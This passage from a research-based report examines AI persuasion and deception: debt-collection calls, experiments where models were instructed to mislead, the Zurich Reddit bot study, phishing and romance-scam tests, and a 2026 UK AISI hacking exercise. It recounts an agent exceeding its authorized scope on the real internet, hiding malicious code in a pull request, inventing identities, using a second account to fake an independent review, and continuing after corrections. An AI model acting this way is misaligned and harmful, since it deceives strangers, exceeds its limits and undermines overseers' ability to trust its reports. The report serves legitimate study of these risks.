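Two other differences could explain the human callers' success without any greater skill at talking. They made 29% more calls a day at the start, and they were more likely to phone a borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents or colleagues, which puts pressure on the borrower through people he knows. From April 2022, the company stopped all calls to emergency contacts before the fifth day, but the AI still collected 9.4 points less than people by the fourth day. Choi and colleagues estimate that longer waits between calls explain less than 2 points of the 9-point gap on the first day of contact.

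That leaves the conversations themselves. In the first call that a borrower answered, the AI's conversations were on average 31 seconds shorter than the human callers', after adjusting for the time of day. Borrowers weren't much more likely to hang up on the AI in the first ten seconds, so they didn't simply refuse to talk to it. But the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and the share who paid the same day was 18 points lower.

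Borrowers who had promised the AI that they would pay were also 20 percentage points less likely to do so by the end of the day than those who had promised a person. The real difference may be larger, because the human callers also counted promises to pay by the following day, while the AI counted only promises to pay the same day. Borrowers who made a promise to a human caller were 25 points more likely to pay that day than borrowers who didn't, compared with a difference of 13 points for the AI.

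Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding because people don't think they owe machines anything and are less embarrassed to let one down. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, because borrowers chose whether to promise. A skilled caller may have obtained promises from people who seriously intended to pay, while the AI accepted any promise.

Embarrassment also came up in *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026), a survey experiment on 3,514 people in eleven European countries. Participants felt more empathy from a human debt collector than from an AI one, but also more stigma. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a debt-collection company, and present lower stigma as an advantage of AI. It may well help borrowers, but if shame is part of what makes people pay, a caller who causes less of it will also collect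 less.

By contrast, in two field experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, undisclosed AI agents outperformed human debt collectors by 49% to 94% when the emotion the AI displayed suited the situation. The AI agents were also more accurate than people at displaying the emotion the job required, whether positive or negative. Borrowers in Choi and colleagues' study knew they were talking to a machine because the lender used an obviously artificial voice.

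These experiments and the sales calls suggest that whether people realise they are dealing with a machine matters at least as much as what it says. The comparison is only suggestive, because the companies, scripts and borrowers also differed. An experimenter could test this by giving the same AI caller a natural voice and telling only half the borrowers that it was an AI.

An employer might accept a worse caller if it costs almost nothing. When Choi and colleagues subtracted the human callers' salaries, the AI roughly matched people on small debts. On larger debts, the lender still lost money by starting with AI when cases were weighted by the sum owed. The calculation leaves out the cost of hiring and training more than 2,000 callers, which would favour the AI, and the cost of developing the software, which would favour people.

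### A year after the first call

After almost a year of calls from people, the borrowers who had first spoken to an AI for only four days had still repaid about 1% less of the original late payment than the other group. They were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment, which 60% of the other group missed. Among borrowers with at least a year of payments left, the difference was 1.3 points for the twelfth payment.

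A less effective first call from a human did no lasting damage. Borrowers first called on a weekend paid 1.5 points less that day, and those who got an inexperienced caller paid 1.1 points less, but both differences soon disappeared. Choi and colleagues conclude that contact with AI may alienate people from the company. They acknowledge that even their least effective human callers did much better than the AI, so a person as ineffective as the AI might have caused the same lasting harm.

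The lender's rules suggest another explanation for the later missed payments. The lender normally assigned borrowers who fell behind again to the same kind of caller as before. People in the AI group had therefore learned that paying late meant a few days of calls from a machine, which may be easier to ignore than calls from a person. That could have led them to pay late more often, even if they felt no resentment.

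The lender upgraded its AI callers five times, mainly to help them understand speech better, but this didn't clearly help with any of these problems. The largest improvement raised the amount collected in the first five days by 3 points, but the people who took over on the sixth day collected less, so the total hardly changed. The long-term damage didn't shrink either. Language models should handle complicated replies much better than these scripts did, and their voices may soon be hard to tell from human ones. Choi and colleagues suspect that people may then assume every caller is an AI and become less cooperative with human callers too.

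## Models told to deceive: quizzes, Reddit and fraud

In several experiments, people have instructed language models to mislead others or to pose as human beings. These experiments show how well a model deceives when told to, but not whether it would do so unasked. Some also included human deceivers, though few if any of them did so for a living.

### Paid to recommend the wrong answer

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz. Of these, 888 answered ten questions on trivia, illusions and future events, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others exchanged messages about each question with one of 354 human persuaders or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Software randomly assigned the persuader to argue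 for the right answer or the wrong one. The human persuaders earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they promoted.

The quiz takers knew that their adviser might be a person or an AI, and that its advice "may or may not be helpful". They therefore had more reason to be suspicious than the people who bought e-books from a chatbot.

| Adviser | Correct answers when the adviser argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the adviser argued for the wrong answer |
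|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was better than the human persuaders at both helping and misleading. When it argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell 15.1 percentage points below that of people working alone, about twice the 7.8-point fall that the human persuaders caused. Liu and colleagues also report that quiz takers chose the wrong answer they were steered towards 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% of the time with a person, a difference of 10.3 points (95% interval 5.9 to 14.8). But people working alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time, so most of these apparent successes would have happened without deception.

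Dishonest advice lowered the quiz takers' earnings and honest advice raised them. Someone who received each kind for half of the questions would get about 69% right with advice from Claude, compared with 70% with a human adviser or no adviser. Quiz takers evidently couldn't tell honest advice from dishonest advice well enough to benefit from having an adviser.

The human persuaders had a financial incentive, but they were ordinary members of an online panel. They wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70. They were more like the random laypeople in the later contest with debaters than like salespeople or fraudsters.

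### Losing trust in a confident adviser

Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, quiz takers followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a person's. This lead fell by about one point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth, while the human persuaders did equally well throughout. Most of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer, so quiz takers became harder to deceive without ignoring much good advice.

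People seem to have trusted Claude less after catching it in a lie. Once someone had rejected one of its false arguments and remained at least 80% sure of the right answer, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. Catching a human adviser in the same way made almost no difference. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but it suggests that people judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same bad advice. Claude also had to lie on about half of the questions, which gave people far more chances to catch it than a careful deceiver would.

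In a follow-up, the researchers replaced Claude with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and compared it with the first experiment's human persuaders on the types of question used in both experiments. DeepSeek was no better than the humans at promoting right answers. When it promoted wrong ones, quiz takers followed it 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the human persuaders. The follow-up had no human persuaders of its own, so differences between the two groups of quiz takers may account for some of that gap. There was also more room to mislead people than to help them, because quiz takers working alone already got most questions right.

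Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded people partly by sounding certain. It used words such as "completely" and "definitely" more than the human persuaders did, and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. In a statistical model of five text features, these words accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead. Message length accounted for about 4.8 points, though that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. DeepSeek used such words even more than Claude did but was less persuasive. Confident wording may well have helped, but message length explains these results at least as well. Later Claude models also lost their lead over champion debaters when researchers limited how much and how fast the models wrote.

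### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

People may care much more about whether their government is deceiving them than about a trivia answer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

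One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, brought it down to 10%.

Most people moved much less. On average, the standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against one. A version without safeguards raised it by 13.6 and lowered it by 12.1. Arguing for the truth was therefore no more persuasive on average, although it produced more of the very large changes. With the version without safeguards, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points away from it, while 7% of those who heard the case for one moved that far towards it. People rated the chatbot as about equally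 unbiased whichever side it took, so its dishonesty was evidently not obvious to them.

The researchers later told the model to use only accurate arguments, and then tested four newer models. The table covers only conversations in which they told the model to promote the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
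| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 97% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so a developer can make a capable model that resists this use. The safeguards on the other three newer models didn't make them resist it.

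Lying more didn't obviously help. Among the three newer models that obeyed, Gemini made the largest share of false claims and had the smallest effect, while Claude made the smallest share and had the largest effect. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its effect by about 60%. In about 15% of the conversations with that instruction, GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue the opposite. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than without the instruction.

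This result differs from those of the policy experiments, in which chatbots gained nothing from made-up facts. Both sides of a policy question usually have true facts to support them. A false theory has fewer, so a model limited to true claims can make only a weaker case for it.

It can still mislead people with largely accurate claims. In the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate, belief rose by 11.5 points with standard GPT-4o and by 5.1 points with the version told to be accurate. The chatbot chose suggestive facts and left out their context, much as Tarsney's car maker did when it advertised its safety award, so someone checking one claim at a time would find little wrong.

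Corrections more than reversed the false beliefs, but they came immediately and addressed the specific claims the chatbot had just made, which a real deceiver wouldn't arrange. The deception had less effect on what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said whether they would share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the proportion who would publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments in favour raised that proportion by at most 9 points across the four models, and no increase was clearly different from zero.

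All participants started undecided, so committed sceptics might be much harder to convince. People who trusted AI more changed their views more, in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. No human persuader took part, so Costello and colleagues can't say whether a practised conspiracy theorist would have done better.

### Using manipulative tactics, and succeeding with them

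A model can try to manipulate someone and fail, so Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured attempts and effects separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They define "propensity" as how often a model uses manipulative tactics and "efficacy" as how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour.

The nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. Two thirds of them discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to favour one side. One version of Gemini also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics, while the other had instructions not to deceive people or invent anything. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

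Everyone rated their views again afterwards and then had chances to act on them, for example by signing a petition, investing a small bonus, or giving up part of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and charities, but participants didn't learn this until the end.

A language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Yet both versions changed beliefs about policy and won support for petitions more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions.

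The results for the other subjects were less consistent. On investments, both versions beat the cards on three of four measures, and the version told to manipulate was better than the other at strengthening views people already held. On supplements, the version told to manipulate reversed people's preferences more often than the cards or the other version did. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so these studies can't show whether the tactics caused these differences.

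People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other people or raised doubts about the world around them. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. The model may also have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting.

Manipulation as a whole may still work, despite the weak results for manipulative tactics. Both versions of Gemini hid their goal, just as the shop assistant hid her commission, so even the version told not to deceive people may have bypassed their judgement. The experiment therefore measured how much a model gains by adding cruder tactics to a hidden goal. It didn't compare Gemini with human manipulators, since the control group only read cards. Results also varied a great deal between countries, and people in India usually responded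 differently from those in Britain and the United States.

A model's tendency to manipulate also seems to depend on the task. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings, which ranged from negotiations to work that a model does on its own. In each setting, they ranked the models by how often they manipulated. The average correlation between these rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one setting was almost no help in predicting its rank in another.

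The causes also differed. Instructions and incentives had the largest effect on how often models manipulated when they had a reason to misrepresent what they would do later, while task difficulty mattered most when they had a reason to misrepresent a fact. With only six models to rank, each correlation is very uncertain, but their average is so close to zero that a general score for "manipulativeness" is hard to justify.

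### Invented identities on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and can publicly credit a comment that succeeds. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that a University of Zurich team posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The forum's members didn't know they were being studied. The researchers reviewed the replies before posting them but didn't tell members that an AI had written them.

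The accounts made more than 1,700 comments. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor and a domestic violence counsellor, among others. Linch notes that another posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch also reports that the model was GPT-4o and that it ranked in the 98th percentile of the forum's real users at changing minds.

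The moderators, who learned of the experiment only when the researchers disclosed it, called it "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Members had discussed painful subjects with invented people, and none had agreed to take part in research. Ho (2025) reported that Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment". The university stood by its approval of the study but indicated that the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

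A rank at the 98th percentile doesn't prove exceptional skill, because it doesn't show how often the accounts changed anyone's mind. If 90% of the forum's users never persuaded anyone, because most of them comment casually, an account that succeeded even occasionally would rank above the 90th percentile. Everyone who posts there has also said they are willing to reconsider, which makes them easier to persuade than most people.

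For a fair comparison, the researchers would have had to randomly assign each post to the AI or to motivated human writers with the same time to reply and the same freedom to invent a life story. Without that control group, the accounts' success could have come from the quality of the writing, the effort put into each reply or the false identities. Someone who claims to have survived an assault gains an authority that an honest commenter may lack, whether a person or an AI writes the comment. The paper is also still unpublished, so other researchers can't check how the team counted successes or chose which posts to answer.

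OpenAI has tested its models on material from the same forum without deceiving its members. Linch explains that models wrote arguments similar to those on the forum, and contractors rated their quality against human ones. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that the forum's moderators considered OpenAI's work with an offline archive acceptable and said they had helped more than a dozen other research teams.

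The two percentiles measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show what GPT-4o gains from a live audience or from lying. OpenAI's contractors judged how good an argument looked, while the forum's members reported whether their own opinions had changed, and a well-made argument can convince nobody. The human arguments in OpenAI's test also came from a self-selected group, so the 78th percentile is relative to a different population of writers.

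Linch argues that the Zurich test is more realistic because it was unethical, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will also lie. That is a good reason to take the setting seriously, but the test still lacks a comparison with human liars. Linch is more impressed by how readily the model lied than by its exact rank, though the researchers who reviewed its comments share responsibility for those lies.

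### Phishing messages

Phishing messages pretend to come from someone trustworthy and usually ask the recipient only to follow a link. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared personalised emails written by AI with emails by human experts, using 101 recruited participants. The click rate was 54% for both the AI's emails and the experts', 56% for AI emails that people had been able to revise, and 12% for the control group's emails.

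All three kinds of personalised email clearly did better than the control emails, but it is less certain that AI matched the experts. If the four groups were about the same size, each had roughly 25 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two of them was nearly 30 percentage points. About 40% of the people who received AI emails said the personal details increased their trust, compared with about 20% of those who received the experts' emails, but the AI emails didn't get more clicks. A click doesn't necessarily lead to a stolen password or lost money, so the click rates overstate how many people a real attack would harm.

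*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) makes a similar comparison for text messages, using GPT-4. It had only 25 targets, who ranked the messages and said which they would click, so it recorded intentions rather than behaviour. Both studies used models that are now at least about two years old.

A model only has to write about as well as an expert to be useful to criminals, because they can then send convincing personal messages to far more people for the same money. This is the weak version of the claim about AI influence, applied to crime.

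### A week of friendly messages

Other frauds take much longer. In romance baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone over weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could build the necessary trust. For seven days, 22 people texted with two partners they believed were human. One was a trained person and the other was an AI agent that relied mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The conversations stayed platonic, and the researchers told participants the truth at the end.

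Participants gave the AI higher overall trust scores, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). On the last day, each partner asked participants to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). But the AI and the human partners recommended different kinds of app and gave different reasons, so some participants may have found the AI's suggestion more useful.

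The AI seems to have succeeded largely by paying attention. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described it as "a very good listener". In arguments about policy, by contrast, AI won by supplying facts. Attention is also easy for a machine to sustain because it doesn't get bored or tired, while the human partners were doing this as one of their duties at work.

Those human partners had only six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues expect real scammers to do better, because they may have months of practice and many work under threat of punishment. The volunteers had agreed to talk with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the AI didn't have to get a stranger to reply, which is difficult. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out before the end. Asking someone to install a harmless app is also a much smaller request than asking for their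 savings, so the result is weak evidence of how many people would lose money.

Some participants briefly suspected that the AI wasn't human, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses and denials. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked it out. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Choosing between two partners, knowing that one is a machine, is also much easier than becoming suspicious of a friendly stranger without warning.

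Software was even worse than people at detecting the scams. The researchers ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three commercial content filters, and none of the filters correctly identified any of the scams. The few messages they flagged were innocent. But one of the filters caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which use threats and urgent demands. The early part of a romance scam is just friendly conversation, so the text may contain nothing that reveals the motive.

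Criminal organisations already use language models, mainly to help their workers. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them trafficking victims forced to take part. All 34 interviewed since late 2024 used ChatGPT in their daily work, for tasks such as translating messages and drafting replies. None described a fully automated scam.

The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models. The operations also left the final stage, in which the victim hands over the money, to their most experienced members. They have to notice changes in the victim's mood and answer objections immediately, and a mistake could waste weeks of work. This suggests that the criminals still value human skill at that stage, though their choice may be based more on caution than on any test of what a model could do.

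## Agents that deceived people without being told to

The people who ran these scams and experiments told the models to deceive someone. Arguments about takeover usually suppose a system that starts deceiving on its own, because a lie helps with whatever it is trying to do. A well-documented case with real people on the other end comes from a British government test in July 2026. During the test, an AI agent used invented identities to push malicious code into a stranger's software project. (An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.)

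### A hacking exercise with live internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can attack computer networks by testing them on simulated ones. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes an exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on one of these networks. Seven models made 122 attempts at two versions of the exercise. AISI gave them open internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to see the models' full abilities.

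In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions on the real internet that AISI had not authorized. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, 17 came from Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. Sol's two actions occurred in one of its 35 runs.

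Those figures are a poor basis for comparing the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI hasn't shown that it tested the models under matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used. Some of the 19 actions were technical steps, such as connecting attack tools to the public internet, and didn't involve trying to persuade anyone. Most of the incident's evidence about deception comes from a single run.

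### What the agent said

In that run, the agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words related to the exercise's theme. It found a real network-scanning program and wrongly concluded that it was part of the exercise. A coincidence involving a developer's email domain seemed to confirm this. The agent then planned to get malicious code into the program and wait for an automatic update to install it on a machine inside the simulated network.

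Strangers can propose changes to a project like this one, but its maintainer decides which to accept. The agent opened an account and proposed a working bug fix with malicious code hidden in it. It also emailed developers under invented names, urging them to accept the change. It kept up the effort for about 34 hours.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, noticed the hidden code while looking for projects to work on and posted a public warning. Willison (2026) reproduces the agent's responses from AISI's technical report. The agent replied that "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything" (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change). Using a second account, it then claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware. It then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

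AISI also had a summary of the agent's reasoning, which shows that the agent planned to delay the second account's message "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". This is better evidence of deliberate deception than the transcripts of Cicero's broken promises, which don't show what Cicero was planning when it made them. The agent's behavior also meets Jones and Bergen's standard for strategic deception, since it could describe its own code accurately but gave a false description when the truth would have kept it from getting the result.

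### Who was taken in

The agent hid that it was a machine. Demir told Reuters, in an interview carried by NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, that he assumed he was arguing with a person "because it was clearly lying to me". The agent was less successful at hiding its purpose. Demir began to doubt his conclusion after replies from the two accounts, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request without accepting the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

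The lie failed largely because it concerned a file that anyone could open. People who have only a speaker's words to judge by detect lies little better than chance, but Demir could test the code itself. A false witness would probably be more useful for a claim that readers can't check, such as whether a company treats its customers well. Luck also played a part, because a student who wanted to improve his CV was reading that page in the same week. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

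Human fraudsters also post fake reviews and reply to critics from second accounts, and a failed attempt on one project can't show whether the agent was better at this than they are. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher quoted by NDTV, said that the incident "crossed the line from autonomous hacking to interactive deception", which describes the agent's independence rather than its skill. A single agent researched the developers, wrote the code, sent the emails and ran both accounts with nobody directing it, and under the weak version of the claim about AI influence, that independence matters more than skill.

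### Role-play, loose instructions and a set task

There is a good case that the incident shows less than it seems to. AISI had asked the agent to break into a network, removed the filters that might have stopped it and connected it to the internet. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. AISI hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people or to keep their attacks off the internet. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also wrongly implied that the agent could solve the exercise only by going beyond the intended limits.

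The agent doesn't seem to have had a secret goal of its own, either. Nobody told it to lie, but it did so to get the protected data that AISI had asked it to look for. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

The agent's strongest excuse is that it may have been playing a part. In its reasoning, it often treated the developers as characters in the exercise, and lying to a character is closer to bluffing in a game. Suppose the laptop shop sometimes sends in actors to train its staff. An assistant who mistakes a real customer for an actor and invents a fault in the cheaper laptop still deceives him, and he may still buy the wrong machine. But she didn't decide to cheat a real customer, because she thought he was an actor.

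Some of the evidence counts against these excuses. The faulty prompt can't explain all the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The agent had also considered whether it was dealing with the real world. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". The agent still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

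### Correcting the mistake

If a mistaken belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should stop it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) by replaying the incident on a simulated internet. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let Mythos 5 continue from there and separately asked it what the attack would do.

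With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it still carried on. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. "Continuing" included carrying out, attempting or preparing for a harmful action. When the researchers then added a section headed "do not attack", Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 replays.

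The first result is hard to reconcile with innocent role-play. It is as if the shop assistant agreed, when a colleague asked, that the man was a real customer, then went back and told him the same lie. But the second result supports the complaint about loose instructions. A plain prohibition, which AISI's original instructions lacked, stopped the attack in 22 of 25 replays. Mythos 5 seems to have responded much more to being told to stop than to learning that someone would get hurt. The prohibition still failed in three replays, a high rate for anyone relying on it, although AISI notes that limits would normally appear in the user's or developer's instructions rather than in a summary.

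Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In one, Mythos 5 took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as bait left by the exercise's designers, though many real programmers keep such files. Another was that no legitimate exercise would require attacking a real stranger, so this stranger couldn't be real. That argument is circular because it assumes the exercise required the attack.

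All of these arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Random errors would have favoured each conclusion some of the time. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when they reasoned badly. This remains a hypothesis because they had no access to the training details. They also relied on the models' written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect what produced the behaviour.

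### Whether other models do the same

In Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). AISI's replays started later, with the attack already under way, and many more models continued it. Across ten models, the attack continued in 42% of 2,250 replays. A model may therefore be unlikely to begin a deception but fairly likely to continue one already in its own notes.

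In a broader test, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and offered a chance to attack an outsider. The table shows how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what they mainly wrote in their reasoning when they didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
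|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

These are rates of attack, and deceiving a person is only one step in some of the attacks. Opus 4.8, for example, created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%. The outsiders were simulated, so the test can't show whether the models would have fooled real people.

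Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5 in this test of alignment. AISI (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits people give it. But the newer models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. They may behave better, or they may only be better at noticing when they are being tested. By contrast, the test may overstate how often GPT-6 Astra would attack real targets, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

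Developers also report similar incidents with their own models. Järviniemi and colleagues cite several at Anthropic, including one involving Mythos 5 in another hacking exercise. They also cite attacks on real targets by models from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

### What a lasting deception requires

Deceiving strangers for a day and a half is much easier for an agent than hiding a plan from its makers for months. To sustain a deception, an agent must keep the same aim, accurately track what the other person knows, and keep its story consistent. An AI system may also need its copies to tell the same story, since many of them can talk to different people at once.

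Mythos 5 pursued the same plan through repeated setbacks, and in the replays it didn't give up even after 16 corrections. But its aim came from AISI and would have ended with the exercise. The incident provides no evidence that Mythos 5 carries a hidden aim from one task to the next, which a long deception would require.

The agent was only partly right about what other people knew. It evidently recognised that readers couldn't see who controlled the second account, and that a reviewer who seemed independent would carry more weight. But it had mistaken two strangers for part of an exercise they had never heard of, and its denials did nothing to stop a suspicious reader from running the code.

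The agent's clearest failure was contradicting itself. It first denied that its proposed change contained anything malicious. Later, SC Media reports, it claimed to have left the malicious code there by accident after private testing. Anyone following the discussion could compare the two statements. A human liar under pressure might make the same mistake, but making it often would make it hard to keep a secret for six months.

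The agents cooperated across runs to some extent. One Mythos 5 agent left its account details where others could find them, along with written instructions on how to coordinate, according to iTnews. Later agents used what it had left. This was more cooperation than AISI had asked for, but the agents were sharing resources rather than a cover story, and did so in public messages. The two accounts that vouched for each other belonged to a single agent, so their stories were easy to match.

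Having many copies of an AI can also make a secret harder to keep. At a 2% weekly risk of exposure, one liar has a 59% chance of going undetected for 26 weeks, but ten copies that are checked independently have only a 0.5% chance of all going undetected (0.98^260). One exposed copy could also lead people to investigate the rest. The risk is lower if the copies rarely have to say anything false, or if the same check covers all of them. Holding many conversations makes a chatbot cheap as a persuader, but it also gives the chatbot more chances to contradict itself.

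The agent also made no apparent effort to hide its plan from AISI. It described its deceptions in reasoning that AISI could read afterwards, and AISI reports that none of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack its systems. The activity still went on from 25 to 28 July before unusual traffic leaving the test system revealed it, because AISI had no monitoring built to watch the runs as they happened. This agent deceived only outsiders, whereas the system in Bostrom's takeover scenario would have to deceive the people who inspect it.

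Motivated reasoning could mislead inspectors even if nothing in the system is trying to deceive them. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding about a separate incident, in which Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Anthropic concluded that its monitoring software, which reviews records of such reasoning after the event, would probably not have flagged that case. An overseer who trusted the record would have formed a false belief, which would also count as deception under Tarsney's definition. This kind of deception may be harder to catch than a planned lie, because the record contains no mention of a lie.

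## Election campaigns and influence operations in 2026

A political campaign needs thousands of people to vote its way, whereas the agent in the British test needed only one maintainer to accept its code. Most of those voters aren't looking for the campaign's messages, so its success depends on reach (how many people receive a message and give it their attention) as well as on how well the message persuades them. Most experiments avoid the problem of reach by paying people to take part. Campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026, which used AI on a large scale for the first time, had to find an audience without paid participants.

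### Conversations before three elections

The most prominent experiment with real candidates appeared in *Nature* in December 2025. Lin and colleagues had chatbots talk with voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. The American part involved 2,306 people, who knew they were talking to an AI and rated their support for the candidates on a 0-to-100 scale. The median conversation lasted about six minutes.

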